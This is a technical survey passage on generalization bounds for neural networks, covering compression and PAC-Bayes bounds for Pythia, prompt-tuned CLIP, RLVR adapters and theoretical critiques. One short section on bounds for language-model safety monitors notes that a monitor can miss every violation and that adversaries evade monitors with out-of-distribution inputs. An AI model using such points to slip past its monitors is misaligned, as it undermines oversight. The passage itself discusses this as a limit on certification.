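Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Its developers published the training data, a text collection called the Pile, along with copies of the models saved during training. This let Finzi and colleagues pick the copy of each model that had seen about 20 tokens per weight. They quantized the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard method that rounds weights while limiting the change in each layer's output.

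The bound improved with size, as the training loss did, but the two largest terms of the penalty stayed the same. At 4 bits per weight, $C\ln V$ is about 1.50 nats and the smoothing cost is 0.53, whatever the size of the model. Only the quantization gap and the loss variation shrank. The fitted curve for the loss variation is

$$S \approx 0.27 + 8337\,N^{-0.54},$$

so its contribution falls from about 0.28 nats at 70 million weights to 0.11 at 7 billion. The limit of 0.27 probably reflects the unpredictability of text, which even a perfect model would face.

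Finzi and colleagues left out the largest model, the 12B, because it did not quantize properly, so the trend is untested at that scale. They suspect a drop in the learning rate was the cause, since the 12B was the only model whose saved copy came from the end of training. The two smallest models had too few saved copies near the right point in training, so the researchers interpolated their values.

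With 4 bits per weight, the bound on the generalization gap can't fall below about 2.1 nats, however large the model is. The bound can vanish with scale only if larger models need fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this, based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. The rounding error in their analysis depends on the trace of the Hessian's square root, and the number of bits per weight falls if that trace grows more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$. However, they conclude from their measurements only that the trace grows more slowly than $N$, which is not enough to show that the number of bits per weight falls. The spectra they plot are for the 70-million-weight model, and the quantization method in the analysis requires too much computation to run.

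### Estimating information from the training curve

Finzi and colleagues also estimate how much information a model contains without counting its weights. Before training, a short program can generate the whole network from its architecture and a random seed. Any further information in the trained model comes from the data. They estimate how much with a prequential code, which Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier had already applied to deep networks.

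A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first token using the model's predicted probabilities, with a code length equal to the model's loss on that token. Both then train on the token in the same way, so their models still match, and they use the updated model for the next token. At the end, the receiver has both the training text and the trained model. The total code length is the area under the training-loss curve.

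Someone who already had the final model could encode the text at a cost of the final loss per token. Subtracting this leaves an estimate of the information in the model:

$$I(h) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{D}\big[\text{loss of the model before token } k - \text{loss of the final model on token } k\big].$$

This is the area between the training-loss curve and the final loss. The area is small when a model's loss falls quickly and then levels off, even if the model has many weights.

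The scaling law predicts how the area grows. The terms $E$ and $A/N^a$ don't change during training, so they cancel, leaving

$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{B}{k^{\beta}} - D\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \approx \frac{\beta B}{1-\beta}\,D^{1-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.37$, the information grows as $D^{0.63}$, more slowly than the amount of data $D$. The measured Pythia curves gave about $6\times10^5\,N^{0.5\pm0.1}$ bits. Since $D$ is proportional to $N$, the information per token falls as models grow.

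At the sizes Finzi and colleagues tested, this estimate gives looser bounds than quantization. For a billion weights, the fitted curve gives about 19 bits per weight, compared with 4 for the quantized model. They put the crossover at about 20 billion weights in one place and 30 billion in another, both larger than the largest Pythia model. The crossover depends heavily on the exponent, which is uncertain. With the estimate at a billion weights held fixed, exponents of 0.4 and 0.6 put the crossover at about 13 and 50 billion weights.

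The estimate is also not guaranteed to be an upper limit on the description length. It subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the text according to the final model's loss, but someone who has the model might be able to encode the text in fewer bits. In that case, the estimate subtracts too much and makes the model look simpler than it is. For example, if a network trains on random tokens and its loss never falls, the estimated information is zero. But every batch has changed the weights slightly, and specifying their exact final values could take many bits.

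Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the training curve is evidence that complexity is low but does not explain why. If the loss had followed a different curve, the same calculation would have given a different rate of growth. Even if the estimate is right, the smoothing term would shrink only as $D^{-\beta/2}$, so ten times as much data would reduce it by about a third. They suspect that a better way of handling the unbounded loss would remove this term.

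### A code based on a teacher's choices

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prequential estimate with a valid code. This code describes a student model trained on text that it generates and a teacher model selects. The teacher is usually a network of the same design that trains on real data. A prequential code, by contrast, must reproduce the exact training text, including details that no model could predict.

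The sender and receiver start with the same student and the same random number generator. At each step, the student can generate a numbered list of candidate batches of text. The sender uses the teacher to select one, by a rule that makes the selected batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution, and transmits only the batch's number. The receiver regenerates the batch without needing the teacher or the real data, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

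If the teacher's distribution is $Q$ and the student's is $P$, the expected length of each message is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + 2\log_2\!\big(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big) + 5.21 \text{ bits},$$

with the KL divergence measured in bits. When teacher and student agree, almost any candidate will do and the message is only a few bits long. The message is longer when the teacher prefers text that the student rarely generates. For models with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the cost per token was 10 to 100 times lower than with a prequential code.

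Nobody could run the full encoder on batches of normal size, because finding an acceptable batch takes about $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ candidates. Qiu and colleagues instead sample each batch directly from the teacher, which trains the student in the same way. They then add up the bounds on the expected message lengths, and argue that the actual length would be very close to this total under typical training conditions.

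With this code, larger models get better bounds, even on a fixed amount of data. Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes for one pass over 2 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text, and of CIFAR-5M, a set of small images that the models processed one pixel at a time. On both datasets, larger models had lower bounds and lower test loss.

The bound also improved under compute-optimal training, where the code took about 1 bit per weight. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, going from 4 bits per weight to 1 cuts the sum of the complexity and smoothing terms from 2.0 nats to about 0.6. Qiu and colleagues' bound was better than the one they calculated for an idealized 4-bit quantization that loses no accuracy. The number of bits per weight kept falling as models grew, following a power law when they excluded the smallest models. If this continued indefinitely, the bound on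 the generalization gap would approach zero, but their largest models have only about a billion weights.

Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss, because they learn more from each token. This held as the number of weights grew about 100-fold. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of up to eight networks, each with 77 million weights, also shortened the code needed to reach a single network's final loss. Part of the advantage comes from extra computation, since the receiver must retrain the student and the code length doesn't count that work. Qiu and colleagues think that using more computation to encode small models might shorten their codes too.

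The code length also changes when a model of fixed size is trained repeatedly on the same data. In one experiment, a model was trained for many passes over 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but after about one pass the penalty rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound was lowest at that point. With a fixed number of bits per weight, the code length would have stayed the same because the number of weights did not change.

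These bounds cover the student, not the teacher or a model trained in the ordinary way. Calculating them requires access to the whole training process, so the method can't bound the error of a finished model such as LLaMA2-70B from its weights alone. Someone could train a student to imitate LLaMA2-70B, but the bound would apply only to the student.

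## What do the bounds certify for a fine-tuned or prompted language model?

A bound for a language model trained from scratch has to account for everything the model learned, which usually takes millions or billions of bits. Bounding a pretrained model that has been adapted to a task is much easier because the code has to describe only the change, as with the image classifiers that started from ImageNet weights. This holds provided that the pretrained model does not depend on the task data. The change might be a prompt (instructions in ordinary text) or an adapter (a small set of numbers that modifies the weights). All the task examples count towards the bound, since none are set aside to fit a prior.

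### What a prompt or an adapter costs

A language model can serve as the prior over prompts. It assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these is the prompt's prior probability $P(h)$. The term $\ln(1/P(h))$ in the Occam bound is then the prompt's total log loss in nats. The table shows the penalty for 5,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, assuming that an ordinary phrase has a log loss of about 3 nats per token.

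| What the code describes | Length (nats) | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompt fixed in advance) | 0 | 1.7 |
| 30-token prompt, language-model prior | 90 | 9.6 |
| 300-bit adapter | 208 | 14.5 |
| 30-token prompt, all 50,000 tokens equally likely | 325 | 18.1 |
| All weights of GPT-2 small, 2 bits each | 172 million | 13,100 |

These are square-root penalties. If the 30-token prompt in the second row made no mistakes on the sample, the kl form would bound its error at 1.8%.

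### Prompts for an image classifier

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors that can be compared. To build a classifier, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "This is a dog", and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose prompt vector is closest to the image's vector. The weights stay fixed, so only the prompts are fitted to the task.

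Their greedy search imitates a prompt engineer who tries too hard to reduce training error. It lengthens one class prompt at a time, trying the tokens in CLIP's 49,408-token vocabulary and keeping the one that gives the lowest training error. They also evaluated handwritten prompts. They used LLaMA-7B as the prior. The results below are for the larger of two versions of CLIP.

| Task | Prompts | Training error | Test error | Bound, uniform prior | Bound, LLaMA prior |
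|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | greedy | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | greedy | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | greedy | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| fMoW (satellite images) | greedy | 51.4% | 54.7% | 72.3% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet | handwritten | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

Even the uniform prior gives bounds far below the error rate of guessing, because there are so few possible prompts. Ten prompts of ten tokens take about 1,560 bits to encode, compared with 166,000 bits for CIFAR-10's training labels. The prompts are therefore too short to encode random labels. When Akinwande and colleagues randomized a growing share of the labels, training and test accuracy fell together.

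The LLaMA column may be too optimistic for the greedy prompts. Working backwards from the published bounds gives each class prompt a negative log-probability of about 15 nats. The uniform bounds match prompts of ten tokens, so this would be only 1.5 nats per token. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, the six-word question "Does this input contain hate speech?" has a negative log-probability of 40 nats under Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and nothing in greedy search favors natural English. The two models differ, and the prompts may have been shorter than ten tokens, but 15 nats is still surprisingly low. The uniform bounds do not depend on this figure.

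With 20 training images per class, the greedy prompts for CIFAR-10 had a training error of 2.0%, a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63.4%. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors had a test error of 3.8%, but its bound was 259%, which is vacuous. The prompts had the useful bound because their description was shorter, but the linear classifier generalized better for reasons that the bound does not capture.

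### A prompt tuned on 160 examples

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* tests whether a more informative prior helps when examples are scarce. Madras, Safyan and Zhang used Gemini both to detect hate speech in online comments and to define the prior over prompts. They conditioned the prior on a short introduction identifying the text that followed as a prompt for detecting hate speech. This conditioning makes suitable prompts much more probable, and the prior is valid as long as the introduction doesn't depend on the sample.

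An automated search that minimized the bound selected the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which has a complexity of 17.4 nats. This prompt had a training error of 13.1% on 160 examples, a test error of 11.2% and a published bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. A search for accuracy alone selected a much longer prompt, with a complexity of 83 nats. Its training error was lower, at 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1% and its bound was vacuous. One small dataset can't establish that shorter prompts generalize better, but the result is in the expected direction.

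The published bound omits a factor of 2 that appears in the paper's formula. Including it raises the bound to 61%, which is vacuous for a two-class task. However, the formula is a loose approximation to the kl form. Inverting the kl form with the same inputs gives 37%, so the prompt does have a nonvacuous bound.

### Reinforcement learning with random answers

Prompts can carry only a little information, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model's weights. In RLVR, the model writes an answer, a program checks it (for instance, by running unit tests), and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Yuxuan Zhu, Rohan Alur and Daniel Kang derive bounds for this kind of training in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

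The difficulty is that a language model draws its answer at random, so the same model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The distribution of answers also changes with the weights. Zhu and his co-authors separate the randomness from the model with the Gumbel-max trick. Suppose the model gives token $v$ the score $\ell_v$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Instead of drawing a token from the resulting probabilities, one can draw a number $U_v$ between 0 and 1 for every token, set $\xi_v = -\ln(-\ln U_v)$, and choose the token with the largest value of

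$$\frac{\ell_v}{\tau} + \xi_v.$$

Sampling selects each token with the probability the model gives it. If we draw all the noise for an answer in advance, the answer is a fixed function of the question, the noise and the weights. The noise has the same distribution for every model, so the Occam bound applies.

Let $A(h)$ be the model's expected accuracy on new questions and $\hat A(h)$ its average accuracy on $m$ sample questions with $g$ answers to each. If the adapter takes $C$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

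$$A(h) \ge \hat A(h) - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt g}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

This is a lower bound because higher accuracy is better. The proof bounds the error from sampling questions and the error from sampling answers separately, which produces the factor in front of the root. A simpler argument removes that factor by treating each question and its $g$ noise draws as a single example, whose average accuracy lies between 0 and 1, and applying the Occam bound once. With the 64 answers per question used in the experiments, this would shrink the penalty by about a ninth.

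### A large teacher and a small student

About half a million questions can support an adapter of only a few kilobits. Training such a small adapter directly by reinforcement learning works poorly, because one reward for a whole answer gives little information about which tokens were good. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a three-step procedure called Progressive RLVR.

The first step is to train a teacher, Qwen3.5-4B (an open model with 4 billion weights) with a standard LoRA adapter of rank 64. In the next step, called on-policy distillation, a student with a far smaller adapter writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token. Finally, the student's adapter weights are rounded to five levels and compressed with an arithmetic code. The bound counts only the bits in the student's adapter, so the teacher can be any size.

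The student's adapter uses TinyLoRA, which combines the main directions of each pretrained weight matrix using random matrices generated from a fixed seed. Only the coefficients of the random matrices are trainable, 16 for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in all. The compressed adapters take between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte.

The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their adapters were on average 14,796 times smaller. Training the small adapter by reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered the certified accuracy by 15% on average. A standard LoRA adapter of rank 1 gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

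### What the reinforcement-learning bounds certify

Zhu and colleagues report that the certified accuracy is "9–51%" above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's. These are percentage points. On Text-to-SQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, they give a certified value of 0.56, compared with 0.04 for the base model and 0.64 for the student. That is a gain of 52 points, or 1,300% in relative terms. (This calculation uses the training reward, which also has a value of −1 for malformed queries. That doubles the range, and the formula then gives a penalty of about 0.12 instead of 0.08, so 0.52 may be closer to the right figure.)

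The base accuracies below come from subtracting the improvements reported in an experiment on transfer between domains. The penalties come from the theorem and include about 2 points for scoring only 4,096 sampled questions.

| Domain | Questions | Adapter (bits) | Base accuracy | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 25% | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 31% | 7.7 |
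| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 38% | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 5% | 6.0 |

Since the smallest margin over the base model is 9 points, the certified accuracy must be at least about 34% in mathematics, 40% in programming and 47% in general knowledge.

The calculated penalties match the reported gap of 6 to 11 points between the bounds and the students' accuracy on the training questions (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*). This match is expected because a bound always differs from training accuracy by exactly its penalty. The gap therefore does not show how close the bounds are to accuracy on new questions.

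The two accuracies are probably close here because training used only a small share of the questions, but this also weakens the result. Each training run had 200 steps with 64 questions per step, so it used at most 12,800 questions. The teacher and student runs together used at most 25,600, which is under 6% of the questions in any domain. The rest had no influence on those runs. A hold-out bound on 4,096 of the unused questions would subtract about 2 points, with no penalty for description length, and would also apply to the teacher, which is more accurate than the student. If the compression bound for mathematics counted only the 25,600 questions that training could have used, its penalty would be about 36 points before accounting for sampling error.

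Zhu and colleagues used hold-out bounds of this kind in their experiment on transfer between domains. They evaluated each student on the other three domains, where the compression penalty disappears because the student never trained on those questions. Nine of the twelve bounds were above the base model's accuracy. The mathematics student did best, with a bound on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The Text-to-SQL student's bound on mathematics was 4 points below it, so good performance on one task doesn't guarantee an improvement on another.

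The bounds support the claim that the student gives more correct answers when it has one attempt per question. This is narrower than the conclusion Zhu and his co-authors draw, that their training gives the base model new capabilities. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, in *RLVR vs. Distillation*, note that in mathematics, RLVR often raises single-attempt accuracy without increasing the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts. Their own work suggests that RLVR improves accuracy on easier problems while reducing it on the hardest ones. Distillation can improve both measures, but Progressive RLVR distils from a teacher trained by RLVR, so its students may share the teacher's limits. On Text-to-SQL, some of the gain may come from learning the required output format, since an answer in the wrong format counts as a failure.

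### Classifiers that detect safety violations

Developers can also use language models to monitor other AI systems for safety violations. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Safety Monitoring*, a 2026 conference paper, gives nonvacuous bounds for such monitors, even with limited training data. The bounds cover the monitor's classification error and the uncertainty of its predictions. The method uses a form of rounding called LoRA-GT to compress the adapter that turns a language model into a monitor. Shorter adapters had tighter bounds and performed almost as well as longer ones.

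A monitor can have a low average error, and a low bound on it, even if it misses every violation. If 1% of conversations contain a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of only 1%. Certifying the rate of missed violations requires a separate bound computed only on examples of violations, which are often scarce. The i.i.d. condition also matters more for a monitor than for a photograph classifier, because someone trying to evade a monitor will look for inputs unlike its training data, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

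### If the pretrained model has seen the task

All of these bounds require the pretrained model to be independent of the task sample. Suppose a model memorized the answers to 5,000 questions during pretraining. Without any adaptation, it would answer all 5,000 correctly, and the Occam bound would guarantee an error of at most 1.7%, yet it might get most new questions wrong. This would not contradict the theorem, because the prior would have depended on the sample.

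Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be false. CLIP's developers did not publish its training data, although their analysis suggested that any overlap with standard test sets had little effect on accuracy. The same problem affects the reinforcement-learning results. The general-knowledge questions come partly from MMLU and ARC, two public collections years older than Qwen3.5, and the mathematics problems have been public since 2024. Pretraining could have included many of these questions and problems, with answers.

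Splitting the task data does not solve this, because pretraining may have included both halves. As with LLaMA2, the safest remedy is to use examples written after pretraining ended. Developers who adapt a model to private company records may also be able to rule out overlap.

### The knowledge in the pretrained weights

Even without any overlap, these bounds leave most of the learning unexplained. The programming adapter takes 428 bytes, far too little to teach a model to program, so nearly all of that ability is in the 4 billion pretrained weights, which add nothing to the penalty. Akinwande and colleagues make the same point about CLIP. Their bounds explain why people can tune prompts heavily without much overfitting, but this explanation depends on some short prompt already working well, which in turn depends on how well CLIP itself generalizes.

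The prompt bound of 6.3% on CIFAR-10 is not comparable with the 58.2% bound for a network trained from scratch, although Akinwande and colleagues list the two side by side.

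## Do the bounds explain why networks generalize?

A bound can be correct without explaining why a network generalizes. If a hold-out bound puts a network's error below 2%, it may still be unclear why training produced such a good network. People who ask for an explanation may want any of three things. The weakest is a valid bound on error that is lower than the error from random guessing. A stronger one is a quantity that is lower for networks that do better on new data. The strongest is a cause, meaning a property that ordinary training gives to networks for a known reason and that keeps their error on new data low.

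Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list five requirements for a generalization bound. It should be small, vary with network width and depth as the actual generalization gap does, and apply to the network that SGD produces, without modification. It should also rise when more of the training labels are random, and fall as fast as the actual gap when the training set grows. They knew of no bound that met all five.

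The nonvacuous bounds are valid but loose. On CIFAR-10, the best bound with a prior chosen without data is 58.2%. It accounts for only 32 of the 82 percentage points between the error of guessing and that of an ordinary VGG-19, even if we ignore that the bound covers a compressed network.

### The argument that existing theory is enough

Lotfi and colleagues (2022) claim in their title that their bounds are tight enough to explain generalization. They argue that real datasets have a lot of structure, so networks that fit them can have short descriptions, and a network with a short description and a low training error must do well on new data. They are more modest in their closing discussion, where they say that they are only scratching the surface and do not claim that every network that generalizes is compressible.

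Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the co-authors, goes further in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds already describe three supposedly mysterious phenomena. The first is that overparametrized networks, which have more weights than training examples, generalize well. The second is benign overfitting, in which a model that can fit pure noise still generalizes on structured data. The third is double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises around the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again.

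Wilson's common explanation is a soft inductive bias, which is a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out the others. His example is a polynomial of high order $J$, fitted by minimizing

$$\text{data misfit} + \sum_{j=0}^{J}\gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. With $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient on $x^{10}$ costs 1,024 times as much as a constant term of the same size. The polynomial therefore fits simple data with its low-order terms and uses the others only when it needs them. With $J = 150$ it can fit pure noise perfectly, yet it fits structured data sensibly. In another test, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial, for every amount of data and every target function that Wilson tried.

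The example shows that a model can have many parameters and be able to fit noise, yet still generalize well. However, the polynomial is biased toward simple solutions because Wilson gave it an explicit penalty, and ordinary neural networks have no such penalty written into them. Wilson argues that networks acquire a similar bias from their architecture and size. Larger models seem to have a stronger bias, and he calls the reason for this "a fascinating open question".

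### How well the bounds describe the three phenomena

After their random-label experiments, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a useful measure of generalization must differ between a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels. Wilson points out that PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds pass this test. This is an advantage over VC dimension, but the test is easy to pass. Training time would pass it too, since networks take somewhat longer to fit random labels.

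A harder case is a network that fits a mixture of real and random labels. Suppose we replace 20% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels with random ones. About 18% of the labels are then wrong, because a random label is sometimes right by chance. A network that fits every label has to store which ones are wrong and what they say. Even for someone who already knew the correct labels, this takes about 1.25 bits per image, or 62,500 bits in total. With a prior fixed in advance, an Occam or PAC-Bayes bound for such a network will therefore almost certainly be at least

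$$1 - 2^{-1.25} \approx 58\%.$$

If the network predicted the true class of every new image, its error on new data from the same noisy source would be only 18%, all of it from wrong labels. The bound can still be below the 90% error of random guessing, but it can't show that the overfitting was nearly harmless.

In the 2022 paper, the compressed size rose slowly with the network's width, so the bounds favoured small networks even though larger ones tend to generalize better. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a better compression method might reverse this. In discussing overparametrization, Wilson cites the paper as an example of recent bounds that become tighter as models grow, which is the opposite of what it reports. For language models, whether the bounds become tighter with size depends on the code and on how much data each model gets.

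The double-descent result also comes with conditions. Lotfi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, and their bound fell, rose and fell again as the width increased. They got this curve with the subspace dimension fixed at 35,000, ten times the dimension that gave their best CIFAR-10 bound. They expect the bound to get worse again at larger widths, even though the test error does not.

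Wilson cites another of their results, a 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10, as evidence that the bounds can be surprisingly tight. But that bound uses a prior fitted to part of the data, and their own paper says this amounts to a hold-out bound and doesn't explain generalization.

### Do lower bounds go with better networks?

Lotfi and colleagues also changed the data or the network in ways that should help or hurt generalization, and checked whether the bound changed accordingly. They compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 weights. In another experiment, they used a rotation-equivariant network, whose internal features rotate with the input image.

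| Comparison | Lower bound | Expected to generalize better |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true or shuffled labels | True labels | True labels |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional or fully connected | Convolutional | Convolutional |
| The same with the pixels shuffled | Fully connected | Not convolutional |
| Rotated digits, equivariant or ordinary | Equivariant | Equivariant |
| CIFAR-10, narrow or wide network | Narrow | Wide |

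The bounds get most of these comparisons right, which is the best evidence that compressed size tracks something relevant to generalization. But there are only a few comparisons, and for most of them the last column is based on common experience with ordinary networks, not on measured test errors of compressed networks.

Lotfi and colleagues say that rotation-equivariant networks "provably generalize better" on rotated digits. The bounds don't prove this. If one network's error is at most 30% and another's is at most 40%, the second network could still have the lower error.

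In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different widths, depths, learning rates and other settings, and compared over 40 proposed measures of generalization with the networks' actual generalization gaps. Many norm-based measures were higher for networks that generalized better, when they should have been lower. Some of the best measures came from PAC-Bayes bounds and depended on how much noise in its weights a network could tolerate.

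Because averages over many networks can hide failures, Dziugaite and a different group of colleagues judged each measure by its worst setting in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). Every measure they tested, including those that did well on average, had some setting in which it was no better than a coin flip at predicting which of two networks would generalize better. A measure that captured the cause of generalization should not fail like this. Both studies calculated measures from ordinary trained networks, so we can't infer from them how well the optimized PAC-Bayes bounds of 2017 or the compressed sizes would have done.

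Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on different numbers $m$ of MNIST images, using SGD with one image per step, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$. But the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$, and the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$. Two leading norm-based bounds that use these quantities therefore grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, so more data made the guarantee worse. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

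This result is strong evidence against those two bounds, one of which has a PAC-Bayes proof. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), extends the criticism to other bounds, including those of Dziugaite and Roy and of Zhou and colleagues. The experiment does not test those bounds, but it suggests a possible problem for Dziugaite and Roy's. With a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights, the KL divergence includes the squared distance from them. If the squared distance grows as $m^{0.8}$ and the noise levels stay the same, this part of the KL divergence per example falls only as $m^{-0.2}$. However, Dziugaite and Roy optimize both the distance and the noise levels, so their bound might improve faster.

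### When a good classifier has memorized noise

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself, which requires a bound to hold for every model in a class at once. After the random-label experiment, many researchers tried to shrink the class to only the networks that SGD is likely to find. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence can fail even for this smaller class.

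Their main example is a linear classifier trained on $m$ examples with labels $y = \pm 1$. Each input has two parts. The first part is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it reveals the label. The second part consists of $D$ numbers of Gaussian noise, each with variance $32/D$. Starting from zero, a gradient step with learning rate 1 on each example gives the weights

$$w_1 = 2mu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,x_{i,2},$$

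where $x_{i,2}$ is the noise in example $i$. The first set of weights has learned the rule, and the second has memorized the noise in every training example.

Suppose $D = 1{,}024\,m$ and we multiply the classifier's score by the correct label, so a positive result means a correct answer. Each total below varies by about 1 from example to example.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
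|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier makes no mistakes on its training examples and misclassifies about one in 30,000 new ones, because the noise it memorized is almost uncorrelated with the noise in new examples. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, it misclassifies all of them.

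Gaussian noise is as likely to take a value as its negative, so the reversed dataset is as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every classifier that training can produce, on all but a fraction $\delta$ of possible datasets. The datasets left out must be the same for every classifier, and leaving out one from each original and reversed pair would leave out half of all datasets, which is more than $\delta$ allows. The bound must therefore cover a classifier with a true error near 0 and an empirical error of 1, so it can't be much below 1. This is true even if every classifier in the class comes from training and has a tiny true error.

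### Does the theorem apply to PAC-Bayes bounds?

The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the empirical risk can be above or below the population risk. A generalization bound only has to limit how far it can be below, and on the reversed dataset it is much higher. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to a truly one-sided bound, but they argue that it does apply to existing PAC-Bayes bounds.

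We can see why from the kl form of the Occam bound. The same penalty, with an extra $\ln 2$, limits differences in both directions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(h)\,\|\,R(h)\big) \le B(h), \qquad B(h) = \frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

The penalty $B(h)$ depends on the classifier and the prior, but not on the sample. Let $h$ be the classifier trained on the original dataset, with a true error of $\varepsilon$. If the inequality holds on the reversed dataset, where the empirical risk is 1, then

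$$B(h) \ge \mathrm{kl}(1\,\|\,\varepsilon) = \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

On the original dataset the empirical risk is 0, so the bound on the true error is $1 - e^{-B(h)}$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$. For a classifier that makes one mistake in 30,000, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore at least 99.99%. No prior fixed before seeing the data can avoid this. Removing the extra $\ln 2$ makes almost no difference, and the same argument works for PAC-Bayes bounds with a spread-out posterior. A hold-out bound avoids the problem because the classifier has not memorized the noise in the held-out examples.

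The theorem doesn't contradict the nonvacuous bounds for real networks, because it concerns particular constructed problems. We can also reverse the argument and use a nonvacuous bound to limit a network's error on a second dataset. For the 600-unit MNIST network, the right-hand side of the 2017 kl bound was 0.094. If the stochastic network's true error is close to its test error of 3.4%, its error on a second typical dataset from the same source can be at most about 14%. That dataset can be made from the training set by any fixed procedure that preserves the distribution, such as reversing the noise. The bound therefore shows that the stochastic network has not memorized its training images in the way the linear classifier has. It doesn't show this for the original SGD network.

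Nagarajan and Kolter found the same problem in a trained neural network. They placed points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which sphere a point was on. As the number of training points $m$ grew, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. This new dataset is as likely as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it, even with about 60,000 points. The boundary between the two classes usually lay between the spheres near a random new point, but near a training point it bulged far enough to put the matching point on the other sphere in the wrong class.

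Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities around the training data. Compression and added noise might give good bounds by removing these irregularities. This is plausible, but they don't construct a similar dataset for MNIST or other real images. They also say uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

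### A reply using a surrogate

In the linear example, we could delete the noise weights $w_2$ and get a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that this would not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes, and that no uniform convergence bound can be extended to the original.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) compares the learned classifier with a surrogate, a related predictor that may fit the training data less well but has a smaller generalization gap. It applies uniform convergence to the surrogate and separately bounds how much worse the learned classifier can be. The surrogates include a version of the classifier with the noise removed and a random predictor that keeps only part of the information in the training data. The paper proves bounds of this kind for classifiers that fit the training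 data perfectly and for which ordinary two-sided uniform convergence fails.

The separate argument is short for the linear example. The classifier without $w_2$ is always right, so the original is wrong only when the two disagree, which happens on about one new input in 30,000. Uniform convergence can therefore be part of an explanation even when it fails for the learned classifier itself.

However, this calculation relies on the noise being Gaussian and independent of the label. For real photographs, nobody knows which part of the input is noise or how it is distributed. The reply shows that a surrogate can in principle support a bound on the original network, but it doesn't extend the 58.2% bound to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

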